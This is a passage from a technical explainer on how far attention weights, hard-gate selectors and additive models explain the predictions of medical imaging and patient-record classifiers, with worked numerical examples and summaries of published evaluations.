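A gated network can easily give the same weight to evidence for and against a diagnosis. Suppose the network for the three-patch slide has two hidden units, with 4 and −4 as the entries of both V and U, and 1.5 for both entries of w. The rounded results are:

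| Patch | Feature | Unit 1 (tanh × sigmoid) | Unit 2 (tanh × sigmoid) | Raw score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| B | −2 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Unit 1 responds to features far above zero and unit 2 to features far below zero. The classifier needs both kinds of information to diagnose correctly, so training is likely to give A and B high weights.

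Ilse and colleagues nonetheless had a reason to offer the weights as a guide to the important regions. They assumed that a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is positive, and negative otherwise. Under that rule, a positive slide gets its label from its positive patches alone, so those patches should ideally receive the high weights. They described the weights only as a proxy for patch scores, and hoped doctors could receive a few regions to inspect along with the diagnosis.

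Their evidence came from small datasets. One had 100 colon images, which counted as positive if they contained any epithelial cells, the cells in which colon cancer starts. Attention reached an AUC of 0.968, against 0.940 for the best fixed rule. In the image they show, the heatmap largely matched the epithelial cells that experts had marked. On 58 breast images, the gated form of attention (0.799) did about as well as plain averaging (0.796). They judged the heatmaps by eye and did not address patches whose presence makes a slide negative, leaving them for later work. Patch B is close to being such a patch, so the three-patch slide falls outside the setting in which they proposed reading the weights this way.

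### Exact contributions from a patient record

The order of events in a hospital record matters as well as their content. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, so its internal state at the tenth visit also reflects the previous nine. An attention weight on that state therefore applies to information from all ten visits. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) avoids this mixing by using recurrent networks only to compute the weights. Each quantity that the weights multiply comes from a single visit.

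Each diagnosis, drug or procedure code k has a learned embedding e_k, and a visit's embedding v_j is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. One recurrent network gives each visit a weight α_j, and the weights of all visits sum to 1. Another gives each visit a list β_j of factors between −1 and 1, one for each number in the embedding. The model adds up α_j β_j ⊙ v_j over the visits, and a linear classifier with weights W turns the total into a logit. Once α and β are known, only sums and products remain, so the logit splits exactly into one contribution for each code at each visit (plus a constant):

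ω_jk = α_j × W(β_j ⊙ e_k) × x_jk

where x_jk is 1 if code k appears at visit j and 0 if it doesn't. With a single number per embedding, a code with e = 2 at a visit with α = 0.6 and β = −0.5, and a classifier weight of 1.5, contributes 0.6 × 1.5 × (−0.5 × 2) = −0.9. The weight α alone would show that the visit counted, but not that the code lowered the risk.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure, with 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN had an AUC of 0.8705, practically the same as an ordinary recurrent network (0.8706) and well above logistic regression on counts of codes (0.7900). They also examined the model's prediction for one patient, who had skin problems for some time and then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The model predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the early skin codes contributed little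 and the recent heart codes a lot. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%. Adding two drugs for the irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered it from 24.7% to 21.7%, and the drugs' contributions were negative. This only shows that the model's estimate falls when the record contains those drugs, although Choi and colleagues took it to suggest that proper medication can reduce the patient's risk.

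The drug example also shows a limit of the exact contributions. Adding the drugs reduced the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those codes had not changed, because the recurrent networks computed new values of α and β. The contributions divide up one prediction with α and β held fixed, so they don't show how the prediction would change if a code were missing, or why the recurrent networks produced those weights. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) reused the formula to forecast blood glucose. It found no benefit in reading the record backwards in time, which Choi and colleagues had presented as an imitation of how doctors work.

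### What a weight leaves out

Slide models rarely have RETAIN's linear last step, and their users normally see only a map of the attention weights. In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) raise four objections to reading this map as an explanation of the prediction.

*The weights enter the prediction non-linearly.* Each weight multiplies a patch's features, and further layers then process the weighted average. Suppose the classifier computes the logit as −2 + 5 × max(0, z − 1), where z is the weighted average of a single feature. While z stays below 1, the weights can change without changing the logit. Above 1, any change in z changes the logit by five times as much. A high weight therefore shows only that the classifier received a lot of a patch's information. A patch with a low weight can also be decisive if its features are large.

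*The weights have no sign.* The map colours patches A and B alike, although B counts against cancer. On a real slide, B would correspond to a benign mimic, normal tissue that looks like cancer. A model may need to give it a high weight to rule cancer out, and a pathologist who sees it highlighted on a slide labelled "cancer" could easily mistake it for the tumour.

*Attention weights usually don't show which class a region supported.* A model that sorts slides into benign, suspicious and malignant has three logits but usually only one set of weights. A bright region on the attention map may have supported any of the three classes, or one region may have supported "benign" and another "malignant".

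*The weights don't show interactions between patches.* For example, a slide might have two tumour patches, each with a feature of 3 and a weight of 0.3, while all other features are 0. The classifier above then gives an average of 1.8, a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Removing either patch's contribution while keeping the other weights fixed lowers the average to 0.9, the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12. The positive diagnosis therefore depends on both patches together, but the map shows only two moderately important regions.

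RETAIN's contribution scores have a sign and refer to a particular diagnosis, and its last step is linear, so the objections about non-linearity, sign and class mostly do not apply to it. Inputs still interact inside the networks that compute α and β. Javed and colleagues instead propose a slide model whose logit is a sum of patch scores, which a later section covers.

All four objections concern how much each patch contributed. They don't rule out the more modest use Ilse and colleagues intended, helping a doctor find the relevant regions. A map could do that reliably without showing exactly how much each patch contributed.

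### Do high weights find the right patches?

Testing this requires data in which the important patches are known. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built such data as sets of 250 items. The items were generated numbers, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. A rule determined each set's label. Under the simplest rule, a set was positive if it contained any item of a key type. Under an AND rule it had to contain two key types, and under an XOR rule exactly one of the two. The models were trained with labels only for whole sets.

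For each of the nine combinations of data and rule, the researchers chose the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy, as a developer would. They retrained each one 100 times with different random starting values. They used AUC to measure how well the attention weights separated key items from unimportant ones in positive sets, and called a result poor if its AUC was 0.65 or lower.

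With the generated numbers and the simplest rule, every one of these models classified all validation sets correctly, so a developer could not have told them apart by accuracy alone. Their attention maps were much less uniform. In one configuration, the best retraining had an AUC 0.74 higher than the worst, so the worst cannot have scored above 0.26 and must have given the unimportant items more weight than the key ones. In the most consistent configuration, the gap was 0.13. On the harder tasks, accuracy was sometimes a partial guide to the quality of the weights, but that quality varied widely even among the most accurate models.

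Haab and colleagues also averaged the weights of 20 models with different configurations, which removed most of the failures:

| Data | Rule | Single models with poor weights | Averages of 20 models with poor weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated numbers | Any key item | 5.3% | 0% |
| Generated numbers | AND | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Generated numbers | XOR | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Any key item | 1.3% | 0% |
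| Digits | AND | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 11.3% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | Any key item | 6.0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | AND | 10.0% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | XOR | 10.7% | 0% |

On most tasks, a single model's weights were informative about nine times out of ten. That is encouraging if the weights are only needed as a hint about where to look, but much less so for someone with one model and no labelled patches to check it against. The averaged map agrees better with the key items, but its drawback as an explanation is that none of the 20 models used the averaged weights to reach its prediction.

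About half the items in positive sets of the simplest kind were key items, whereas a tiny metastasis may occupy a handful of the thousands of patches in a tissue slide. This difference probably matters because a plain average is enough to classify the simple sets but would hide the metastasis. Training on the simple sets therefore does little to make the weights single out the key items, and the poor models spread their weights almost evenly over much of the data. Haab and colleagues report that their results held for other mixtures, except in extreme cases such as very rare key items.

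### Removing patches from real slides

Attention pooling accepts any number of patches in any order, so a researcher can delete tissue from a slide and rerun the model without painting over it. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, used this property to build a set of perturbation tests called HIPPO. They trained attention models to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, using patch features from six pretrained networks. Pathologists had outlined the tumour on every positive slide.

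The best model, which used the UNI network, classified all 129 test slides correctly. When the researchers removed every patch that touched a tumour outline, it still reported a metastasis on 27% of the 49 positive slides, and on 41% of those with large metastases. Removing a wider margin of tissue, up to about a millimetre around the tumour, lowered the 27% to 12%. The model was evidently using the tissue around the tumour as well as the tumour itself. When the researchers inserted a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, into each of 80 normal slides, the UNI model missed it in 33. Three of the other models, all less accurate on the original slides, missed none.

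In another experiment, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a blue square to every negative slide, as if a pathologist had marked it with a pen, and trained a new model. The model classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention map was plausible because it highlighted the metastases. But the map was unfaithful, since removing the metastases did not change the predictions. The model had learned to call a slide positive when the blue square was missing. No patch on a positive slide could display that reason, but the softmax still had to distribute a total weight of 1 among the patches, and the tumour received much of it.

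The objection about signs also mattered in practice. In tests of models that predict survival, the researchers removed the 1% of patches with the highest weights from slides that the models had rated high-risk. In 102 of 256 breast cancer slides (40%) and 30 of 67 melanoma slides (45%), these patches had been lowering the predicted risk. A reader who assumed that the bright regions raised the predicted risk would have been wrong about those slides.

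In another case, the attention map helped researchers find the cause of an error. One model missed a metastasis while giving its highest weights to fat tissue. The researchers suspected that the fat had caused the miss, and confirmed it by removing the fat, after which the model found the metastasis. Adding the same fat to the 48 other positive slides turned between one and five correct detections into misses, depending on the model.

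Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also compared the two approaches on brain tumours in which a model had missed a mutation in the IDH gene. Removing the fifth of patches with the highest attention corrected 16% of these errors. Removing a fifth chosen by a search for the patches that most suppressed the mutation score corrected 76%. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which picks patches by the same effect that the test measures. Still, the two sets of patches typically overlapped by 70%, so similar-looking heatmaps can differ in the patches that decide the diagnosis.

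Removal tests also have limits, because a lymph node with its tumour cut out differs from a healthy one, and the result describes the model's response to an artificial slide. Some researchers now combine attention maps with removal tests. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* uses attention maps as a preliminary tool, then applies HIPPO to test whether the tumour regions are necessary and sufficient for a high-risk prediction.

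### The dispute over "Attention is not Explanation"

The best-known argument about attention began with models that read text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) included two medical tasks, detecting diabetes and distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia, both from intensive care discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

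Jain and Wallace found only modest agreement between attention weights and other measures of word importance. Their main model uses a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before the attention step. In this model, the average rank correlation between the weights and gradient-based importance ranged from 0.38 to 0.47 across the medical tasks. The weights' correlation with the effect of deleting each word was similar. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradient-based importance was much higher, at 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network blends the words together, so that a weight displayed on one word applies to a mixture of many.

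They then looked for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", while the alternative ones emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. In the three-patch slide, weights of 0.15 for A, 0 for B and 0.85 for C also give the original logit, 2 × (0.15 × 3) = 0.9, but the heatmap would now highlight the uninformative tissue. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, because a few informative words decided the prediction and shifting the weights away from them changed it.

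Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a network that is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that network and searched for new weights separately for each text. On the three-patch slide, nobody has shown that a trained model would produce 0.15, 0 and 0.85. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

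Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first fixed all weights at the same value to see whether a task needed attention. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are true. Fixing the weights hardly changed the results on two news tasks, so those tasks could not show whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The second test retrained the model with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary between runs. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

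Another test handed the weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation, to see whether they helped it:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from a model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 |

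The last row comes from their remaining test, in which they trained a complete model to copy the original predictions while moving its attention weights as far from the original as it could. This is a fairer version of the challenge because one network must produce the alternative weights for every text. The training had considerable success. For diabetes, such a model kept an F1 score of 0.775 with weights that differed from the original by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should concern anyone who looks for one true, faithful account in the attention weights, but held that the weights could still serve as plausible explanations.

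The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different sets of attention weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, since another network can use them to learn which words matter. But weights can carry useful information about the task without revealing what the model's output depends on. For example, the blue-square model's weights located the tumours even though its predictions did not depend on the tumours.

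The slide models of Ilse and colleagues process each patch separately before pooling, which makes them more like the simple text network, where attention and gradients agreed fairly well. HIPPO's results show that this does not guarantee that attention is a reliable explanation. Newer slide models use transformers, which mix information between patches, so the blending problem returns. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues repeated the IDH experiment with a transformer, removing the patches with the highest attention corrected 18% or 27% of the missed mutations, depending on how they computed attention, compared with 82% for the search.

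### Training better attention

If ordinary training does not ensure informative weights, developers can add that requirement to the training objective. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) gives the model two attention networks that share patch features and a classifier. The main network produces the diagnosis, while the counterfactual network learns weights that stay close to the main ones but lead to a different prediction. On the three-patch slide, moving a weight of 0.15 from A to B would be enough to change the prediction, since it lowers the logit from 0.9 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.71 to 0.35. The counterfactual map would then be brighter at B than the main map, showing that B is evidence against cancer.

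The training objective adds three terms:

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div

L_cls penalises wrong diagnoses by the main branch. L_diff is small when the main branch gives the correct class a higher logit, relative to the other classes, than the counterfactual branch does. L_div measures the distance between the two branches' raw attention scores, for instance as their average absolute difference. The constants α and λ weight the two added terms.

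Chraki and colleagues tested the method on sets of digit images with known evidence for and against each label. In the first task, a set was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so each digit's meaning depended on the others. The AUC for the sets' labels rose from 85.7% with standard attention to 94.1%. The main map's score for finding supporting digits, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 76.9% to 85.7%. In the second task, which had four classes, that score stayed at 86.8%. The average score for finding both supporting and opposing digits improved far more, from 61.5% to 84.6% in the first task and from 53.1% to 89.7% in the second. Standard attention was bound to do badly on this measure because the test counted its lowest weights as evidence against the label, when a low weight may equally mean that a digit is irrelevant. On five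 pathology datasets, the method's accuracy remained competitive. On one, a breast cancer dataset, removing the patches with the highest weights reduced its performance more than the standard model's, which suggests that its predictions depended more on the tissue it highlighted.

Unlike attention weights, the counterfactual map shows whether a region counts for or against the diagnosis, but it does not give each patch's exact contribution. It also comes from a side branch, so regions it marks as evidence against the diagnosis need the same removal test as those in any post hoc heatmap.

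Better weights would still only show where to look. *SCALE* (November 2026) argues that location alone often fails to explain a slide model, because the relevant tissue features can extend over large regions or the whole slide. It uses attention to help decide where to intervene, then generates altered tissue that moves the prediction towards another class, so that a pathologist can see what changed in the cells. A softmax also never gives a patch a weight of exactly zero, so thousands of faintly weighted patches can together affect the diagnosis without showing up on the map. Jain and Wallace pointed to "hard" attention as a promising alternative, in which the model selects a small part of the input and passes only that to the classifier.

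## Gates that decide which inputs the classifier may see

The faint patches on an attention map can add up. If 100 of a slide's 10,000 patches have a weight of 0.005 each, the other 9,900 still carry half the weight in the average. Some designs therefore place a gate before the classifier. The gate is a learned factor that weakens or removes parts of the input. A soft gate can take any value between 0 and 1, while a hard gate is exactly 0 or 1.

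### Soft gates

In *Attention Gated Networks* (2018), Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues added soft gates to convolutional networks for ultrasound and CT images. The gates were meant to replace the separate network that developers often used to crop the organ of interest before a second network analysed it. Schlemper and colleagues preferred soft gates because hard cropping usually blocks gradients, so developers have to train it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), which is more difficult.

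The gate for location i combines the local features x_i with features g from a deeper, coarser layer that covers more of the image:

α_i = sigmoid(ψᵀ max(0, W_x x_i + W_g g + b) + c)

The network learns ψ, W_x, W_g, b and c during training. It passes on α_i x_i instead of x_i. Because α_i depends on g as well as x_i, similar-looking tissue can get a high factor in one part of the body and a low one in another.

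A low gate factor, like a low attention weight, doesn't hide a large feature. A feature of 10 multiplied by a gate factor of 0.1 reaches the next layer as 1, the same as a feature of 1 behind a fully open gate, and later layers can amplify it.

The ultrasound network identifies which of 13 standard fetal views a frame shows, if any. Its gates act at two intermediate layers, but the classifier also receives a plain average of the deepest layer, which has no gate, so information has another route around the gates. Each location in an intermediate layer also contains information from the surrounding pixels, so closing one gate doesn't remove all information about the tissue at that spot.

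The gates improved predictions, mostly in small networks. On 38,243 test frames, they raised the smallest ultrasound network's F1 score from 0.899 to 0.922, but the largest network's only from 0.931 to 0.933. Schlemper and colleagues also found that the gate maps matched the anatomy of interest. The maps can therefore help locate a structure quickly, but they don't establish that the network ignored everything else.

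### Hard gates and their training objectives

A hard gate needs a second network, the selector, which works as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole input and scores each element, such as an image patch, a laboratory value or a gene.
2. The model builds a mask with a 1 for each of the k highest-scoring elements and a 0 for all others.
3. It multiplies the input by the mask, which sets everything outside the selection to 0.
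4. The classifier computes the diagnosis from the masked input.

If the selector ranks patch A of the three-patch slide first and patch B second, and k is 2, the classifier never receives C. The logit becomes 1 and the probability of cancer 0.73. With k = 1, the classifier receives only A, and the probability rises to 0.998. The choice of k therefore affects the model's prediction as well as which patches are displayed.

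In *SMILE*, Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) use this design for patients with several kinds of data and give each kind its own selector. Their glaucoma model keeps 100 of the 1,024 patches in a photograph of the retina. Their breast cancer model keeps 30 of 1,000 gene-expression values, along with 30 values from each of two other molecular tests. They tried different values of k and chose the smallest one before performance dropped.

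Nobody tells the selector which elements are the right ones, so it has to learn from the quality of the diagnosis. *INVASE*, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, is the usual reference point. Write X for the full input, E for the mask, X̃ for the masked input and Y for the diagnosis. INVASE minimises

D_KL( p(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|X̃) ) + λ‖E‖₀

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the masked input gives the same probabilities as the full input and grows as the probabilities diverge. The second adds λ for each selected element, so the number selected can vary from patient to patient. Besides the selector and the classifier, INVASE trains a baseline network on the full input. The selector generates random masks, and training makes it more likely to produce those that let the classifier perform well relative to the baseline.

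SMILE adds a term from information theory. It starts from the objective

−I(Y; X̃) + β I(X̃; X) + λ‖E‖₀

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Minimising this rewards selections that are informative about the diagnosis and penalises them for retaining other information about the patient. As Yang and colleagues prove, INVASE is the special case β = 0. They give the example of two pairs of features that separate the diagnoses equally well. Counting features can't decide between the pairs, but the added term prefers the pair whose values vary less.

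Mutual information between raw scans is too hard to estimate, so SMILE estimates the middle term from features that its encoders extract. It replaces the first term with an ordinary classification loss and the last with the fixed number k.

The same kind of selector can also produce after-the-fact explanations. *Learning to Explain* (2018), by Chen, Song and colleagues, trains one to find the inputs that carry the most information about an existing model's output. This method, known as L2X, trains the selector together with a new network that predicts that output from the selected inputs.

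### Making a discrete choice trainable

Gradient training needs outputs that respond to small changes, and a top-k choice usually doesn't respond. If the selector's score for patch A rises slightly, the same patches normally still win, the masked input stays the same and the gradient is zero. The method of Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaces the choice of one element with a smooth approximation:

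y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here p_i is the selector's probability for element i, and g_i is noise computed as −log(−log u_i), where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the element with the largest log p_i + g_i would select each element with probability p_i. The softmax replaces that single pick with fractions, and the temperature τ sets how close they come to 0 and 1.

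To select two elements, SMILE makes two independent draws and takes the larger of each element's two fractions. The table shows this for the three patches, with invented probabilities and noise.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Noise in draw 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Draw 1 with τ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Draw 1 with τ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
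| Noise in draw 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Draw 2 with τ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Draw 2 with τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Mask with τ = 1** | **0.74** | **0.54** | **0.16** |
| **Mask with τ = 0.1** | **1.00** | **0.98** | **0.00** |

B wins the first draw although A has the higher probability, so the noise makes the model try different selections during training. At τ = 1 the mask is a soft gate, since C still gets through at 0.16. At τ = 0.1 it is nearly hard, but the gradients vary greatly from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. They replace the fractions with discrete choices when they evaluate the finished model.

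### What the guarantee covers

When a hard gate selects among the raw inputs, changing the discarded ones can't alter the logit as long as the selection stays the same, because the classifier receives the same numbers before and after the change. An attention map can't give this guarantee, which requires no perturbation test to establish.

Implementation details can weaken the guarantee. For its depression dataset, SMILE multiplies the brain scan by a soft mask, so traces of discarded regions may get through, although the final temperature of 0.05 should keep them small. The model also selects 25 connections from a network of 116 brain regions. As Yang and colleagues describe it, however, each region enters the encoder with its full list of correlations with the other regions. The mask removes connections from the graph, but a region that keeps even one connection still gives the encoder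 its correlations with all the other regions.

Even a perfect gate does not show how the classifier combined the selected inputs. A mask value, like an attention weight, has no sign, so a mask that keeps patches A and B marks both with a 1, even if A raised the score for a diagnosis and B lowered it.

The mask also doesn't explain why the selector chose those inputs. The selector reads the whole image, so a discarded region can affect the diagnosis by changing the selection. In the pneumothorax example, a selector could respond to the chest drain by sending the classifier only the edge of the lung, and the drain would never appear in the explanation.

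*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a clinical case of this kind. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which images to pass on, but leave the value out. The classifier can then apply the *right* rule based on the kind of image it receives. Jethani and colleagues prove that a penalty on the number of selected inputs favours this omission. In three simulated datasets where one input determined which others mattered, L2X, INVASE and a similar method selected that input in only 24% to 62% of cases.

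### A diagnosis hidden in the mask

In the extreme case, the selected inputs contain no evidence at all. A selector could examine a whole chest X-ray, work out the diagnosis, and keep only a patch in the empty upper left corner if the patient has the disease, or in the empty upper right corner if the patient is healthy. The corners are the same dark grey in everyone, so they contain no medical information. (They can't be completely black, or the classifier couldn't distinguish a kept corner from a masked one.) A classifier trained together with this selector soon learns to read the diagnosis from the patch's position.

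The resulting model can be very accurate, and the classifier still receives only the highlighted patch. But the selector has made the diagnosis, and the explanation doesn't show how. Researchers call this encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a text example in which the selector passes on a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other.

The training objective favours such a code, so nobody has to design it. If λ is 0.1 in the INVASE objective, selecting 20 patches of real evidence adds a penalty of 2, while selecting a single corner adds 0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove the general result for models that train both networks together and penalise the number of inputs selected. When the input fully determines the diagnosis and there are at least as many input elements as diagnoses, the best solution selects at most one element.

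SMILE's extra term doesn't remove this incentive and may strengthen it. If half the patients have the disease, the corner code provides one bit about the diagnosis, the maximum possible, and nothing else about the patient. Real lung tissue would reveal many more bits, because lungs differ from patient to patient, and the objective penalises those extra bits. It's unclear how much this matters in practice, since Yang and colleagues gave the term a small weight (0.001 to 0.1 on four of their datasets) and estimated it only indirectly.

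Encoding also occurs in practice. Jethani and colleagues let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The classifier couldn't have told ten digits apart by the brightness of one pixel, so it must have used the pixel's position.

### Testing the selection with a separate classifier

Jethani and colleagues propose testing the selector with a classifier that was not trained alongside it. Their test, EVAL-X, trains this classifier on randomly masked inputs, in which each element has a 50% chance of staying visible. The positions of the visible elements are then unrelated to the diagnosis, so the classifier can learn only from their values. The tester gives it inputs masked by the selector and measures its accuracy. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own masks, as the earlier test ROAR does, would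 not work because that classifier could also learn to read the diagnosis from the mask.

They also built a method, REAL-X, that applies the same idea during training. Its classifier learns from random masks, and its selector must find inputs that are useful to that classifier. The results on the digits were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
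| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and guessing would be right about half the time, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

Encoding may not explain all of the decline. INVASE picked much the same pixels for every digit, so its selections could encode little about the label, yet its accuracy dropped by more than 40 percentage points. The evaluator may be partly responsible. A digit image has 784 pixels, so random masks nearly always leave about 390 of them visible, and the evaluator was trained on almost no small selections. Jethani and colleagues checked it against separately trained models, but on simulated data with only 11 inputs. EVAL-X also favours REAL-X, whose selector was trained with a classifier of the same kind.

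A comparison by two radiologists avoids that bias. They ranked the methods on 50 X-rays according to whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 to 3.57 for the other methods. The ranking measures plausibility, but a selector that passes empty corners to the classifier would still rank poorly.

Training with random masks prevents the classifier from learning an arbitrary code, but a selector can still pass on only the evidence that supports one diagnosis. On the three-patch slide, A alone gives a logit of 6 and B alone gives −4. A selector could first predict a diagnosis, then pass on A if the prediction is cancer or B if it isn't. The classifier would agree each time, because both patches are real evidence, but the explanation would omit any evidence against the diagnosis. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation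 Benchmarks* reports two simple encoding schemes that achieve optimal EVAL-X scores.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of case. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs were selected helps predict the diagnosis even when their values are already known. They prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR reliably ranks explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that does. Post hoc methods can have the same fault. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that when explanation methods received the true diagnosis, the few inputs they ranked highest could predict it better than the full set did, a sign that the diagnosis had leaked into the ranking.

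### SMILE's random-mask experiment

SMILE trains its selectors and classifier together, which allows encoding. Yang and colleagues tested how much the selectors contribute by replacing the selectors' masks with random ones. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.7% for breast cancer subtypes, from 92.4% to 80.3% for COVID-19 severity and from 67.4% to 63.9% for depression. They conclude that the selectors capture information relevant to the decision.

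The experiment doesn't rule out encoding, because a selector would beat random masks whether it found the best genes or signalled the cancer subtype by its choice of genes. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 genes from 1,000, and a code for five subtypes needs only five of those combinations. The 70.7% shows that real information is spread widely across the genes, since always guessing the most common subtype would be right only about half the time. It doesn't explain the other 16.6 percentage points, which could come from better gene selection, encoding or both.

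Other results make a pure corner code unlikely on some datasets. In the COVID-19 examples that Yang and colleagues show, the selected patches cover visible lung damage, which a code would not need to include. In the depression dataset, the maps of selected regions overlap substantially between patients and healthy people, whereas a simple code would make them differ. Neither observation rules out a selector that passes on only the evidence for its own conclusion.

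Two further tests would be more informative. The first would run the classifiers from the random-mask experiment on the selectors' choices. These classifiers could not have learned the selectors' code, provided that the masks were drawn independently of the diagnosis. This would amount to an EVAL-X test, with the advantage that the classifiers had trained on selections of the right size. The second would keep a patient's mask but fill the selected positions with values from a patient with a different diagnosis. If the prediction stayed the same, it would depend on the positions and not on the values. Yang and colleagues report neither test. Their comparison with LIME and SHAP would not detect a hidden code, because it measures the model's confidence when given only the selected regions, and a hidden code would keep that confidence high.

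## Models whose score is a sum of visible contributions

Additive models restrict the classifier so that its logit is the sum or average of scores for each part of the input, such as a laboratory value, a slide patch or a square of an X-ray. The heatmap shows the signed contributions that make up the logit. A hard gate, by contrast, limits what reaches the classifier but doesn't show how the classifier uses it.

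### Additive models for patient records

Logistic regression already works this way, with one term per variable, each a fixed multiple of the variable's value. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed multiple with a curve learned from the data:

logit = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

If x₁ is age, f₁ can stay flat until middle age and then climb. Each curve depends on one variable and is the same for every patient, so a doctor can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs.

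*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used such a model, with extra terms for some pairs of variables, to predict death from pneumonia in 14,199 patients. A project in the 1990s had tried to predict which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted to hospital. Its most accurate model was a neural network, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data concluded that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their death rate. The project's researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed,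 so they chose logistic regression instead.

The 2015 model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but as a separate term that a doctor could see and remove. In an invented example, a patient's logit is −2.5 (the constant) + 0.9 (age) + 0.8 (kidney function) − 0.4 (asthma) = −1.2, a risk of 0.23. Without the asthma term, the logit is −0.8 and the risk is 0.31. Leaving asthma out of the data before training would be less reliable, because other variables common in asthma patients could absorb its effect. The model showed only that asthma lowered the score, so someone who knew how hospitals treat these patients had to supply the reason.

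### Additive MIL

Javed and colleagues applied the idea to tissue slides, with patches in place of variables. Their change to attention MIL takes one line. The ordinary model averages the patches and then classifies the average:

logit = classifier(Σ_k a_k h_k)

Additive MIL classifies each weighted patch separately and then adds up the results:

logit = Σ_k classifier(a_k h_k)

If there are several diagnoses, each patch gets a signed score for each of them.

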